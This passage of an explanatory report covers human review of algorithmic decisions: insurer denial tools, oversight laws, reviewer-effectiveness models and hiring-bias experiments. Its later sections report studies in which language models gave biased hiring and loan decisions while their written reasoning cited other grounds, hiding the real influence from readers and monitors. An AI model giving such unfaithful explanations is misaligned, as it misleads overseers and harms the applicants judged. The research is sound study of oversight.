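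The order cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the insurer began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the company that runs it. UnitedHealth started using both at the same time, in 2019, so the increase can't show which of them caused it.

In the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients say they overpaid for their insurance. UnitedHealth wants to reply with the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that on 1 September 2026 the judge allowed UnitedHealth to add that defence and gave the patients until 14 October to name their experts.

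Both lawsuits depend heavily on written promises that medical staff would decide. An insurer that had made no such promise could have avoided the contract claims, so legislators had reason to set a minimum standard by law.

### What the newer laws require of the reviewer

California already barred any "individual" except a licensed physician or a competent health professional from denying care as medically unnecessary. Whether that rule covered software was open to dispute, and it didn't specify what the physician had to read. The Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), in force since January 2025, addresses both gaps. It covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", which makes Cigna's argument about the word "algorithm" irrelevant, and it applies to reviews both before and after treatment.

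Under the act, such a tool may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issues, must make that decision. That person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The act sets no minimum review time and doesn't specifically protect a reviewer who disagrees with the tool.

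Other rules ask for different things:

| Rule | In force | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules | 2024 | A physician or other professional with relevant expertise reviews a medical-necessity denial before the plan issues it |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | No automated system makes a denial, even partly |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | An AI algorithm is not the sole basis for a medical-necessity denial |
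| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director reviews each denial individually, uses independent medical judgment and does not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |

Nebraska's wording is the weakest, because an insurer could argue that even a one-second signature means the algorithm was not the sole basis for a denial. The EU's rule on solely automated decisions raises a similar question. Texas's wording is the strictest, but "partly" is hard to apply when software selects the claims and a doctor then refuses them. Arizona's rule fits the Cigna case best, since a doctor who signs 50 denials at once has not reviewed them individually.

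Federal guidance from 2024 deals with tools like nH Predict more directly. It lets a Medicare Advantage plan use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but the plan can't end care based on that prediction alone. It has to assess the patient's own condition.

State laws such as SB 1120 may not protect employees whose companies pay for their medical care themselves and hire an insurer only to process claims. Many American employers do this, and federal law largely prevents states from regulating their plans.

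### When sign-off is more than a signature

Sign-off does some good only if it stops wrong refusals. For that, four things have to happen in turn. The evidence of the mistake must be in the material the reviewer can open, and the reviewer must read it, recognise the mistake and then refuse to sign. If a, t, c and r are the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened, the share of wrong refusals stopped is:

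share stopped = a × t × c × r

If each of the four probabilities is 90%, the reviewer stops 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of wrong denials. If 5% of Cigna's 300,000 denials had been wrong, this review would have stopped about 9,800 of the 15,000 mistakes. But if the reviewer can't open the file, a is close to zero, so the review stops almost no mistakes, however skilled the doctor is.

Access to the file determines a, time per case largely determines t, and competence determines c. The last step, r, requires authority to refuse and no penalty for refusing. Even then, people tend to accept a machine's recommendation. Recording a reason doesn't stop a mistake by itself, but it gives someone else a chance to find it. The second Cigna doctor in van Terheyden's case gave a poor reason, that the patient had no earlier deficiency on record, but van Terheyden could see why it was poor and challenge it.

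| Condition | PxDx, as ProPublica reported it | California's law since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 1.2 seconds on average | No minimum |
| Access to the file | Doctors did not open it | Reviewer must consider the clinical history |
| Competence | Licensed doctors, whatever the case | Must be competent in the specific clinical issues |
| Authority to refuse | Unclear whether anyone used it | Only the professional may decide |
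| No penalty for refusing | Monthly scorecards showed how fast doctors cleared cases; Cigna denies any incentive to deny | No specific protection |
| Recorded reason | A standard letter | Insurer must explain the denial |

Scoring doctors by the number of cases they clear can discourage them from refusing to sign a denial, even if refusals aren't part of the score. Signing takes one click, while refusing requires reading the file and writing an explanation, so the most careful doctor looks like the slowest. An employer could avoid this by having another doctor check a sample of each reviewer's decisions and basing the score on the results.

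A minimum review time is easy to evade, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else. It would be better to time a few careful reviewers on typical cases and investigate sign-offs that are much faster. The insurer can also test the whole review process by adding denials it knows to be wrong to the queue, as airports do when they show fake weapons to luggage screeners. If reviewers stop only 20 out of 100 of these denials, their signatures offer little protection, even if every reviewer is qualified and spends five minutes per case.

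### Staffing, delay and approval only for refusals

Muney objected that reviewing every denial would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more medical directors. Former executives told ProPublica that the usual review, by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars per denial, roughly the price of the tests. Cigna had therefore often found it cheaper to pay small claims without reviewing them.

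Cigna expected to save about $135 for each nerve test claim it denied. A shorter review, at five minutes for each of the 17,800 claims, would take about 1,480 hours. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, that is around $220,000, or 9% of the expected saving. Fetching the medical records would cost more, perhaps much more, so the main decision is how much of the file to request. For a mismatched code, the cheapest first step may be to ask the treating doctor whether the code is right. Cigna says it pays automatically once a doctor resubmits with a suitable code, so it could ask before denying the claim.

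The harm from a slower review depends on whether the patient is still waiting for care. With PxDx, the patient had already had the test, so a slower review would mostly have delayed a payment. But a patient waiting for a place in a nursing facility may lose days of treatment.

Requiring human approval only for adverse decisions reduces the time spent on review. If PxDx checked five million claims in two months, a five-minute review of every claim would have taken about 417,000 hours, compared with 25,000 for the denials alone. UnitedHealth describes this arrangement, and the Medicare Advantage rules require review by a physician or expert only before a denial. The arrangement also creates a useful incentive to approve claims, because approving one becomes quicker than denying it.

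Limiting doctors' review to proposed denials isn't enough by itself, since Cigna already did this. A reviewer who sees only proposed denials may come to treat refusal as the normal outcome, so the queue should also include some approvals.

The arrangement also depends on wrong approvals doing little harm. If an insurer pays for an unnecessary blood test, it loses a few hundred dollars, but if the bank lends to someone who can't repay, the borrower may suffer more than the bank. The bank should therefore also have people check large loans and a random sample of the other approvals. In hiring, the arrangement saves little work. An employer that picks five of 50 applicants for interview makes 45 adverse decisions, so reviewing only those would cut the work by a tenth.

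## People reviewing biased AI hiring recommendations

In two hiring experiments, reviewers read every file and were free to reject the software's advice, but their decisions reflected much of its bias. Such reviewers should still do better than Cigna's doctors, who, according to ProPublica, signed refusals without opening the files.

Part of the explanation may be automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a cashier might charge £40 for a bag of apples because the till shows that price, or let an unscanned bottle of wine through because the till didn't beep. The strength of the bias varies with the task and screen design, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In one experiment the report describes, 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. They corrected fewer mistakes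 when corrections took extra work, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice that is better than their own judgment, often after seeing the machine make a mistake.

### Choosing three candidates out of five

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington asked 528 American adults from an online panel to choose job candidates to interview. For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five short CVs and choose three candidates. Two candidates had names and club memberships that suggested they were White, and another two appeared to be Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. All were men, and an earlier test had shown that these four CVs were about equally good. The fifth candidate had experience for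 a different job.

The researchers prepared the "AI" recommendations themselves. Each participant filled one vacancy without advice, then one each with balanced, moderately biased and severely biased advice, in random order. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For moderate bias, the researchers copied or reversed the preference for White candidates that they had measured in three real language models. The fifth candidate never got a recommendation.

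Participants who did not choose the fifth candidate had to give two places to one group and one to the other. The table shows how often the advice favoured White candidates and how often participants gave them two places.

| AI advice | High-status jobs, advice / participants | Low-status jobs, advice / participants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – / 49% | – / 41% |
| Balanced | 50% / 49% | 50% / 54% |
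| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% / 75% | 77% / 70% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% / 90% | 100% / 85% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% / 25% | 24% / 23% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% / 9% | 0% / 14% |

Moderately biased advice led people to choose the AI's preferred group at almost exactly the same rate as the AI did. When the bias was severe, people followed the advice slightly less closely but still chose that group in 85% to 91% of cases.

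The design guaranteed the other candidates at least one interview place, so the 90% figure does not mean they had almost no chance. When severely biased advice favoured White candidates for high-status jobs, each White candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others about 55%. Without advice, every candidate's chance was about 75%.

These participants had little at stake, and some paid little attention. The researchers discarded 345 of 2,300 trials (15%) because the participant had picked the unqualified fifth candidate. They dropped another 429 because of an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526. The four qualified candidates were also equally good, so a sensible person in a hurry might well use the AI's advice to choose among them.

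Even a careful reviewer would find it hard to notice moderate bias. Recommending one White and one Black candidate, or two White candidates, looks unremarkable for a single vacancy. The bias appears only in the totals for many vacancies, which no participant saw. An employer therefore has to test for disparity in the final choices, after human review, as well as in the model's recommendations.

An implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious stereotypes, may have helped slightly. People who took it before choosing candidates went against the usual stereotypes, for example by favouring Black candidates for well-paid jobs, about 13 percentage points more often than people who took it afterwards. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The team also measured this difference across all types of AI advice, including no advice, so the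 result doesn't show that the test made anyone better at resisting the AI.

Scepticism about the AI's advice did not reliably protect people from its bias. Among participants who said the advice was unimportant to them, severe bias that matched common stereotypes shifted choices by about 4 points, while severe bias in the opposite direction shifted them by 49 points. The result was exploratory, but it suggests that people are more alert to a bias they already know about.

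### Professionals who had received a warning

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had done sums for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to "hire" or "lend to". The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done well on the sums or repaid more.

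About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a model that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, yet they followed it as readily as the second group followed the fair model.

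Without AI, the professionals tended to prefer women. The fair model removed that preference, and the discriminatory model turned it into a preference for men. The discriminatory model also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair model did little to reduce nationality bias.

Unlike the Washington participants, these professionals often ignored the advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which the researchers interpret as algorithm aversion. The difference may arise because the Washington candidates were equally good, so participants could use the advice to break ties, whereas these applicants differed in education, income and interview score. The bias persisted despite frequent disagreement because people mostly disagreed for reasons unrelated to it. Some overrode the model to suit their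 own preferences.

In later interviews, participants said they would put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

### Cases in which people improved on the software

The broadest evidence on people working with AI comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and combine results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

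*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of such research, gives an example from the same team's 2024 analysis. People were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. For an employer deciding whether to add a reviewer to an existing system, the fall from 73% to 69% matters more than the rise from 55%.

These averages cover tasks ranging from writing to diagnosis, and they measure performance, not fairness. Results varied widely between experiments. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this may reflect other features of those experiments.

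Human review reduced a gender gap in a study of 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal (Kaya and Bogers, 2026, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*). An AI model suggested 100 candidates for each vacancy, and recruiters could use the list, search the database themselves or do both. The recruiters didn't see candidates' names, photos or gender. The researchers divided the rate at which women were chosen by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 would mean equal treatment.

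| How candidates were chosen | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI's list, with no review | 0.70 |
| Recruiters' choices from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters' own searches, ignoring the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters' choices from the list plus their own searches | 0.85 |

The recruiters decided when to use the list, so the vacancies in the last two rows may differ in other ways. The ratios also compare all men and women with a CV online, whatever their qualifications, so they can't show whether the recruiters chose better candidates.

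A randomised trial in American child protection gives stronger evidence. In *Better Together?*, which covered 4,681 cases, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave teams of social workers a risk score for some reported families and not for others. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in the group with scores, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Most of the benefit came in complicated cases, where having the score seems to have freed the teams to discuss what had recently changed in the family. The researchers estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score alone would have done.

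Because of a software fault, a tool used by Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, sometimes showed hotline staff the wrong risk score for a child. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. Most of the errors were small, so this was a fairly mild test of whether people notice wrong scores.

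The Danish recruiters could search for candidates the model had missed, and the child-protection workers knew the details of the latest report. The Washington participants had only five short CVs and four minutes. Reviewers are more likely to be useful to the bank if they can phone an applicant or ask for a missing document than if they only read the model's inputs.

### Ben Green's argument against oversight rules

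Many laws rest on the assumption that reviewers will catch a system's mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argues first that people can't do the job these rules give them. Governments usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its errors, which is harder than making a prediction. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust wrong advice more. Letting people overrule the algorithm can also do harm. American judges have often overridden risk scores to detain people whom the tool recommended for release, and many treated Black defendants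 more harshly than White defendants with the same score.

Second, he argues that the rules make bad systems look safe. An agency can answer complaints about a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, instead of fixing or dropping it. That person may then take the blame. After Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the detective had not chosen to buy it.

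Both hiring experiments support Green's first argument, but the Danish and child-protection studies show that he overstates it, because some reviewers do improve decisions. His second argument depends only on the weaker premise that nobody has checked whether a particular set of reviewers improves decisions, which is probably true of most organisations.

### Replies to Green

One response is to design the reviewer's job better. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) says reviewers need the authority to refuse, the knowledge to spot a mistake, control over their own actions (they aren't exhausted, for example) and the desire to do the job properly. The first two also mattered at Cigna. The Washington participants had complete power over the outcome, but couldn't know that the advice was biased across vacancies. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds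 that designers tend to overlook motivation, which depends on how an organisation arranges the work. For example, someone who approves near-identical screens all day may stop checking them.

Green proposes "institutional oversight". Before a government agency uses an algorithm, it would have to publish a written case for it, with evidence that the proposed human review works. The agency could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved that case. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, and it suits biases that no individual reviewer can see. But approval before launch can't cover later changes in the model or the applicants, so the agency would need to repeat the tests. A private bank would also need a substitute for public approval, such as approval by its board or regulator.

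Human sign-off also has a purpose besides catching errors. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), meaningful control requires, among other things, that a system's behaviour can be traced to a human who understood it and could influence it. A refused applicant then has someone to question, even if that person rarely finds a mistake. This is a good reason to keep a named person involved, but someone who signs without opening the file can't answer questions about it. The requirement also suggests that a recruiter should answer for her individual decisions, and that the manager who bought the system should answer for its overall pattern of bias.

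### Designing the review

The bank could ask reviewers to read each application and record a provisional decision before the software shows them the model's. If the two differ, the reviewer can keep or change her decision but must write a reason. Green, who is generally sceptical of such fixes, cites evidence that a preliminary judgment can improve the final one. The bank can also measure how much the AI sways reviewers by counting how often they switch to its answer.

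The drawback is that each review takes about as long as deciding without AI. The bank could use the method for high-stakes cases and a random sample of the others. For an employer, that sample should include candidates with low scores. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reports in *Meaningful human involvement* that hiring managers often studied the high scorers and rubber-stamped the rejection of low scorers.

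Another option is to show the reviewer several runs instead of one. If the bank runs each file five times, the screen might show "three approvals, two refusals". For the applicant whose "yes" has a probability of 62%, the five runs would disagree about 90% of the time. For an applicant at 98%, they would disagree about 10% of the time. A reviewer who sees a split can tell that the model's answer is close to a coin toss. But unanimous runs may make automation bias worse, because a model with a consistent bias will also give five identical answers. The screen should therefore describe the result as consistency, not confidence or accuracy.

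The bank can then send unstable cases to a second reviewer:

1. If all five runs agree, one person reviews the file.
2. If they disagree, a second person also reviews it, without seeing the model's answers or the first reviewer's decision.
3. If the two reviewers disagree, a senior loan officer decides.

If 8% of 1,000 applications produced a split, the bank would need 80 extra reviews. If each reviewer catches 40% of mistakes, two working independently would catch 64%, since both would miss 36% (0.6 × 0.6). In practice they would catch fewer, because people with the same training and the same file tend to miss the same things. A sample of the stable cases should also go to a second reviewer, because consistent errors never produce a split.

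Allegheny County instead required a supervisor's approval when staff wanted to leave a call uninvestigated despite a very high risk score. This protects children from careless dismissals, but it makes disagreeing with the software more work than agreeing. The labelling experiment suggests that such extra work discourages corrections, although De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff still overrode wrong scores. A rule that requires a second review when runs give different results avoids this problem, because the review happens whatever the first reviewer decides.

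### Measuring detection with planted errors

The bank can test its reviewers by planting errors, just as an insurer can slip wrong denials into its doctors' queue. It takes old files for which experienced staff agree on the right decision, attaches a wrong recommendation to each and mixes them into the normal queue. Reviewers know that tests take place but not which files are tests. The software intercepts each test file after the review, so no letter goes to the real applicant.

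Suppose a reviewer catches 20 of 50 planted errors. Her detection rate is 40%, but 50 cases are too few to measure it precisely. A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson score interval (named after a different Wilson):

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate of 0.4, n is 50, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, which runs from roughly 28% to 54%. A colleague who caught 27 of the 50 might therefore be no better. With 80 caught out of 200, the interval narrows to about 33% to 47%, so it makes sense to pool results for a whole team before judging individuals.

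The planted errors have to resemble real ones. The unqualified candidate in the Washington experiment tested whether reviewers were paying attention, but not whether they would reject the AI's advice, because the AI never recommended him. An employer could learn more by having the AI recommend such a candidate. To test for bias, the employer could plant shortlists that rank a weaker man above a stronger woman. ICO's *Human review* suggests a related exercise, called mystery shopping, in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information.

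### Why the override rate is not enough

The number of times reviewers overrule the AI doesn't show whether they are right, though it is easier to measure than their accuracy. For example, if 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, two reviewers could each overrule 40, with one catching 40 of the errors and the other catching none.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
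| Wrong recommendations overruled | 30 | 2 |
| Sound recommendations overruled | 10 | 38 |
| Mistakes after review | 30 | 86 |

The careful reviewer reduces the mistakes from 50 to 30, while the random one raises them to 86. More generally, if e is the model's error rate, d the reviewer's detection rate and f the share of sound recommendations she wrongly overrules, review reduces mistakes only when:

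e × d > (1 − e) × f

With an error rate of 5% and a detection rate of 40%, f must be below about 2.1%. To check for a rate that low, the test also needs many sound recommendations with known answers. A reviewer who wrongly overruled none of 50 sound recommendations could still have a true f of nearly 6%. Lowering that upper limit to 2% would take about 150, again with none wrongly overruled.

A low override rate can mean that the model is accurate or that reviewers are inattentive. Green notes that some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. If managers set a minimum override rate in response, reviewers could meet it by overruling sound recommendations.

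Override records are more useful when the bank breaks them down by group and by reviewer. If staff overturn 10% of the model's rejections of German applicants but only 4% of its rejections of equally qualified Italians, the reviewers may be adding their own bias, as some of the professionals did in the Joint Research Centre's study. The bank can then investigate, starting with the reviewers' written reasons, and have a second person re-examine the files.

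## Company details in the prompt and bias in AI hiring decisions

Reviewers tend to adopt a model's bias, so an employer would do better to remove it before they see the recommendations. The simplest method is to tell the model not to discriminate. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on Claude 2.0 in 2023. They used a language model to write prompts for 70 kinds of decision about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the demographic details. Claude 2.0 favoured some groups and disfavoured others in some of the decisions, but carefully worded instructions in the prompt greatly reduced both effects.

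In June 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that instructions to avoid bias can fail when the prompt looks more like one an employer would use. When they added a company's name and a description of its culture, models that had treated Black and White candidates almost equally favored Black candidates by up to 12 percentage points.

### The same CVs with and without a company's name

The two researchers asked models to decide, yes or no, whether to interview IT workers. They tested each CV in counterfactual pairs, which are copies that differ only in signs of group membership, in this case the name, pronouns and email address. For example, "Tamika Williams (She/her)" could have the same career as "Todd Baker (He/him)". If a model selects one group for interviews more often, the candidates' qualifications can't be the reason.

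Three of the models were open Gemma models from Google, one was an open model from the French company Mistral, and the other three were commercial. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. The first was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. The second, from Tamkin's team, ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups as well as discriminating against them. The third was to check that any requirement a candidate lacked was necessary for the job. The fourth was a short essay on fair hiring, which included a warning against replacing one bias with another.

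The bare prompt followed earlier tests and left out the employer. The realistic prompt included the fact that Meta was hiring for mid-level IT jobs, along with long quotations from its careers page. The table shows the average gap across the four instructions, in percentage points. A positive number means the model chose to interview a higher share of the Black candidates, or of the women.

| Model | Race gap, bare | Race gap, Meta | Gender gap, bare | Gender gap, Meta |
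|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

Mistral's race gap was almost 10 percentage points larger with rich context than with bare context, a difference called the amplification. GPT-4o already preferred women by nearly four points with bare context, so that setting wasn't entirely free of bias. Each instruction involved only about 220 to 240 decisions per group, so one point is two or three decisions and the smallest figures mean little.

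No instruction worked best for every model. With the Meta details, Mistral's race gap was 4 points under the instruction from Tamkin's team and 15 under the one about unnecessary requirements. For Gemini the order was reversed, with gaps of 11 and 5 points. An employer who tuned the wording on one model could end up with a larger gap by using it with another.

Since every prompt included an anti-bias instruction, these results don't show how much the instructions helped. One reader of the researchers' forum post, *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought in the Wild* (2025), suggested that anti-bias wording might encourage a model to favour minorities. That can't be the whole explanation, because there was hardly any race gap when the same wording was used in the bare prompt.

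### Why company details might matter

Gaps of similar size remained in the three commercial models after Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages from Meta's careers page that praised diversity, an obvious possible cause. The models also preferred Black and female candidates for a job in Texas at Palantir, a data-analysis company. Another reader of the post proposed that a model imitates the screening it predicts such a company would do. One of the two researchers found this plausible, but had no strong guess about why the gaps often grew when the prompt asked for only the best candidates.

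Stricter selection may explain part of both results. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates with the bare prompt but only 40% when the prompt included the Meta details. Like rounding errors, a small change in the margin between "yes" and "no" mostly affects candidates near the cut-off, so the same bias is easier to detect when more candidates are close to it.

By a rough calculation, strictness alone would have raised Mistral's race gap from two points to about four. That leaves another seven or eight points unexplained, so the company details probably did change how the model treated the names. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) offers some support for a hidden bias. In its hiring task, internal signals that influence hiring rates differed between groups even where the decisions didn't directly show a difference.

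### Adding reasoning and a "top 10%" rule

Karvonen and Marks also kept the Meta details in the prompt and had commercial models write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering. They then added to the prompt that the company could interview only 10 of more than 200 applicants and wanted roughly the top 10% of IT professionals. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected almost everyone with this addition, so they used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead.

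| Model | Race gap with reasoning | Race gap with reasoning and the "top 10%" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.9 | 4.6 |

The researchers say the gap disappears with reasoning and returns with the rule. That is a fair description of Gemini's results, but GPT-4o's gap was already almost four points without the rule and grew only slightly with it.

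Percentage points also understate what happened to GPT-4o's candidates. Under one instruction, it accepted 6.3% of White candidates and 12.6% of Black candidates. The gap is only about six points, but a Black candidate had twice the chance of an interview. (New York City's hiring law uses a ratio for this reason among others.)

Each of these changes looks harmless to an employer. A recruiter who adds "we can only interview ten people" to a prompt is describing the vacancy, and is unlikely to think the change needs a new bias test.

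### Why the written explanations gave no warning

Reading the model's explanations may not reveal this bias. Karvonen and Marks searched them for words connected with race and gender, and also had GPT-4o read them. According to their post, they found no sign of racial or gender bias in the explanations from more than 1,000 responses.

The most detailed tests were of Claude Sonnet 4, which was trained to reason at length before answering. Under a milder rule of 20 interviews for 200 applicants, it accepted Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 CVs, the decision flipped when the demographic signal changed, and none of the explanations mentioned race or gender. Some of the flips may have been chance, because the decision can also change between identical runs, but chance wouldn't produce so large a gap in one direction.

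One of the CVs belonged to an IT specialist with a long military career. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, the AI system's assessment was that the candidate had transferable skills and was "interview-worthy despite some format issues". The objections to the same CV under the name Todd Baker were an "outdated resume format" and too much government experience. A reviewer who saw only one of these explanations would accept it.

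The post suggests that the reasoning was so uninformative because a model can judge a CV without writing down intermediate steps. It can form a preference in the calculation that produces a single token, then write reasons that fit it. To carry out a more complicated plan, a model may have to write down intermediate steps, which a reader can then find. The researchers don't know whether the model in any sense "knows" that it is biased.

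In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested this more broadly. They had one model propose details that might affect a decision, created versions of each file with and without each detail, and checked whether the answers changed and whether the reasoning cited the detail. They counted an influence as hidden if the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. On the CVs from Karvonen and Marks, five of seven models had a hidden preference for women, and five had one for Black candidates. The gaps were mostly three to five points, smaller than before, which fits the earlier finding that reasoning can reduce bias.

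They also tested 2,500 invented loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one application and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Two Gemma models approved applications written in a formal tone three to four percentage points more often than informal ones.

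The exception was xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. It mentioned one race-related detail in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan cases it often noted a person's background and dismissed it as irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that the checking software sometimes treated such remarks as reasons for the decision, so their count missed some of Grok's biases. Mentioning race more often makes a model easier to monitor but doesn't necessarily mean it is fairer.

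### Colleges, languages and hobbies

Deleting names, the most natural remedy, did not eliminate the bias when Karvonen and Marks tested it. They removed names and email addresses from résumés and indicated race only through a college affiliation. Half the copies mentioned a historically Black college or university, and the others a mainly White institution. When the prompt included the details about Meta, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral still favored the candidates from Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points. The gaps for the other two open models were between two and three points.

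A correction that the researchers built from explicit signs of race removed most of this gap, which suggests that the models were treating a candidate's college as a sign of race. Part of the preference might still have had nothing to do with race, because employers can also learn something about a candidate's education from the college.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* examined the problem in Singapore using CVs without names. The researchers wrote 100 CVs and made 40 versions of each, changing only languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. A candidate might speak Malay and volunteer at a mosque, or speak Mandarin and build computers for fun. The models could identify ethnicity and gender almost perfectly from these details.

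How well Gemini 3 Flash guessed a candidate's ethnicity or gender depended on which details the CV included. The researchers measured its guesses with a score that reaches 1 when every guess is right. For ethnicity, the score was about 0.97 with languages in the CV and 0.13 without any of the four kinds of detail. Languages barely helped with gender, where the score was 0.47, compared with 0.77 for activities, 0.86 for volunteering and 0.98 for hobbies. An employer who deleted only the hobbies would still leave strong clues to gender.

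The 18 models tended to rank Chinese and Caucasian men highest and Malay and Indian women near the bottom. In head-to-head comparisons with a copy that had no personal details, the best and worst groups' success rates differed by six to seven percentage points on average. Asking the models for a short explanation slightly widened the average gap, although it narrowed the gap for some models.

Some of these details could be relevant to the job. Being in a robotics club suggests technical interest, and an employer in a mostly Chinese city might value Mandarin even if the advert didn't mention it. The researchers excluded jobs that required a particular language, and found a similar ranking in occupations dominated by men and by women. They deliberately chose stereotypical details, so the gaps measure how easily such clues can sway a model, not the rate of discrimination in real hiring.

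An employer can delete hobbies from a CV without losing much useful information, but languages and education are often among a candidate's qualifications. Removing everything that correlates with a group would leave very little of the CV.

### Hiding the information from the model

Removing direct references to race and gender still works better than asking a model to ignore them. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, adapted 65 decisions from Tamkin's study. For each decision, they wrote eight versions that stated different races and genders and one that stated neither. They compared the lead of "yes" over "no" in each of the eight versions with the lead in the ninth.

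Stating race and gender moved GPT-4.1's lead by 3.85 on average, enough to turn an even chance into 98%. Most of this movement was not a consistent preference for one group. Telling the model not to discriminate raised the average movement to 4.85, and asking it to estimate what it would have answered without knowing race and gender raised it to 9.24. These instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, but GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model both still favoured Black people under all of them. An instruction can therefore make the groups' averages more equal while making individual answers less like those the model gives when it doesn't know race and gender.

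Christian and Mazor next let the models send a censored version of the question to a fresh copy of themselves. GPT-4.1 did so in only 24% to 35% of cases when told to ignore race and gender or to imagine not knowing them, and it sometimes left in "he" or "she". The bank could avoid both problems by having its own software remove the details before sending the file to the model. This works with any rented model, but it leaves in clues such as colleges and languages.

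### Changing the model's internal numbers

Karvonen and Marks also tried removing information about race and gender inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. The researchers gave the open models simple prompts about people from different groups and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gives a direction, which is roughly how the activations shift when the person's race or gender changes.

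They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups along that line:

v′ = v − Σ_d (v · u_d − b_d) u_d

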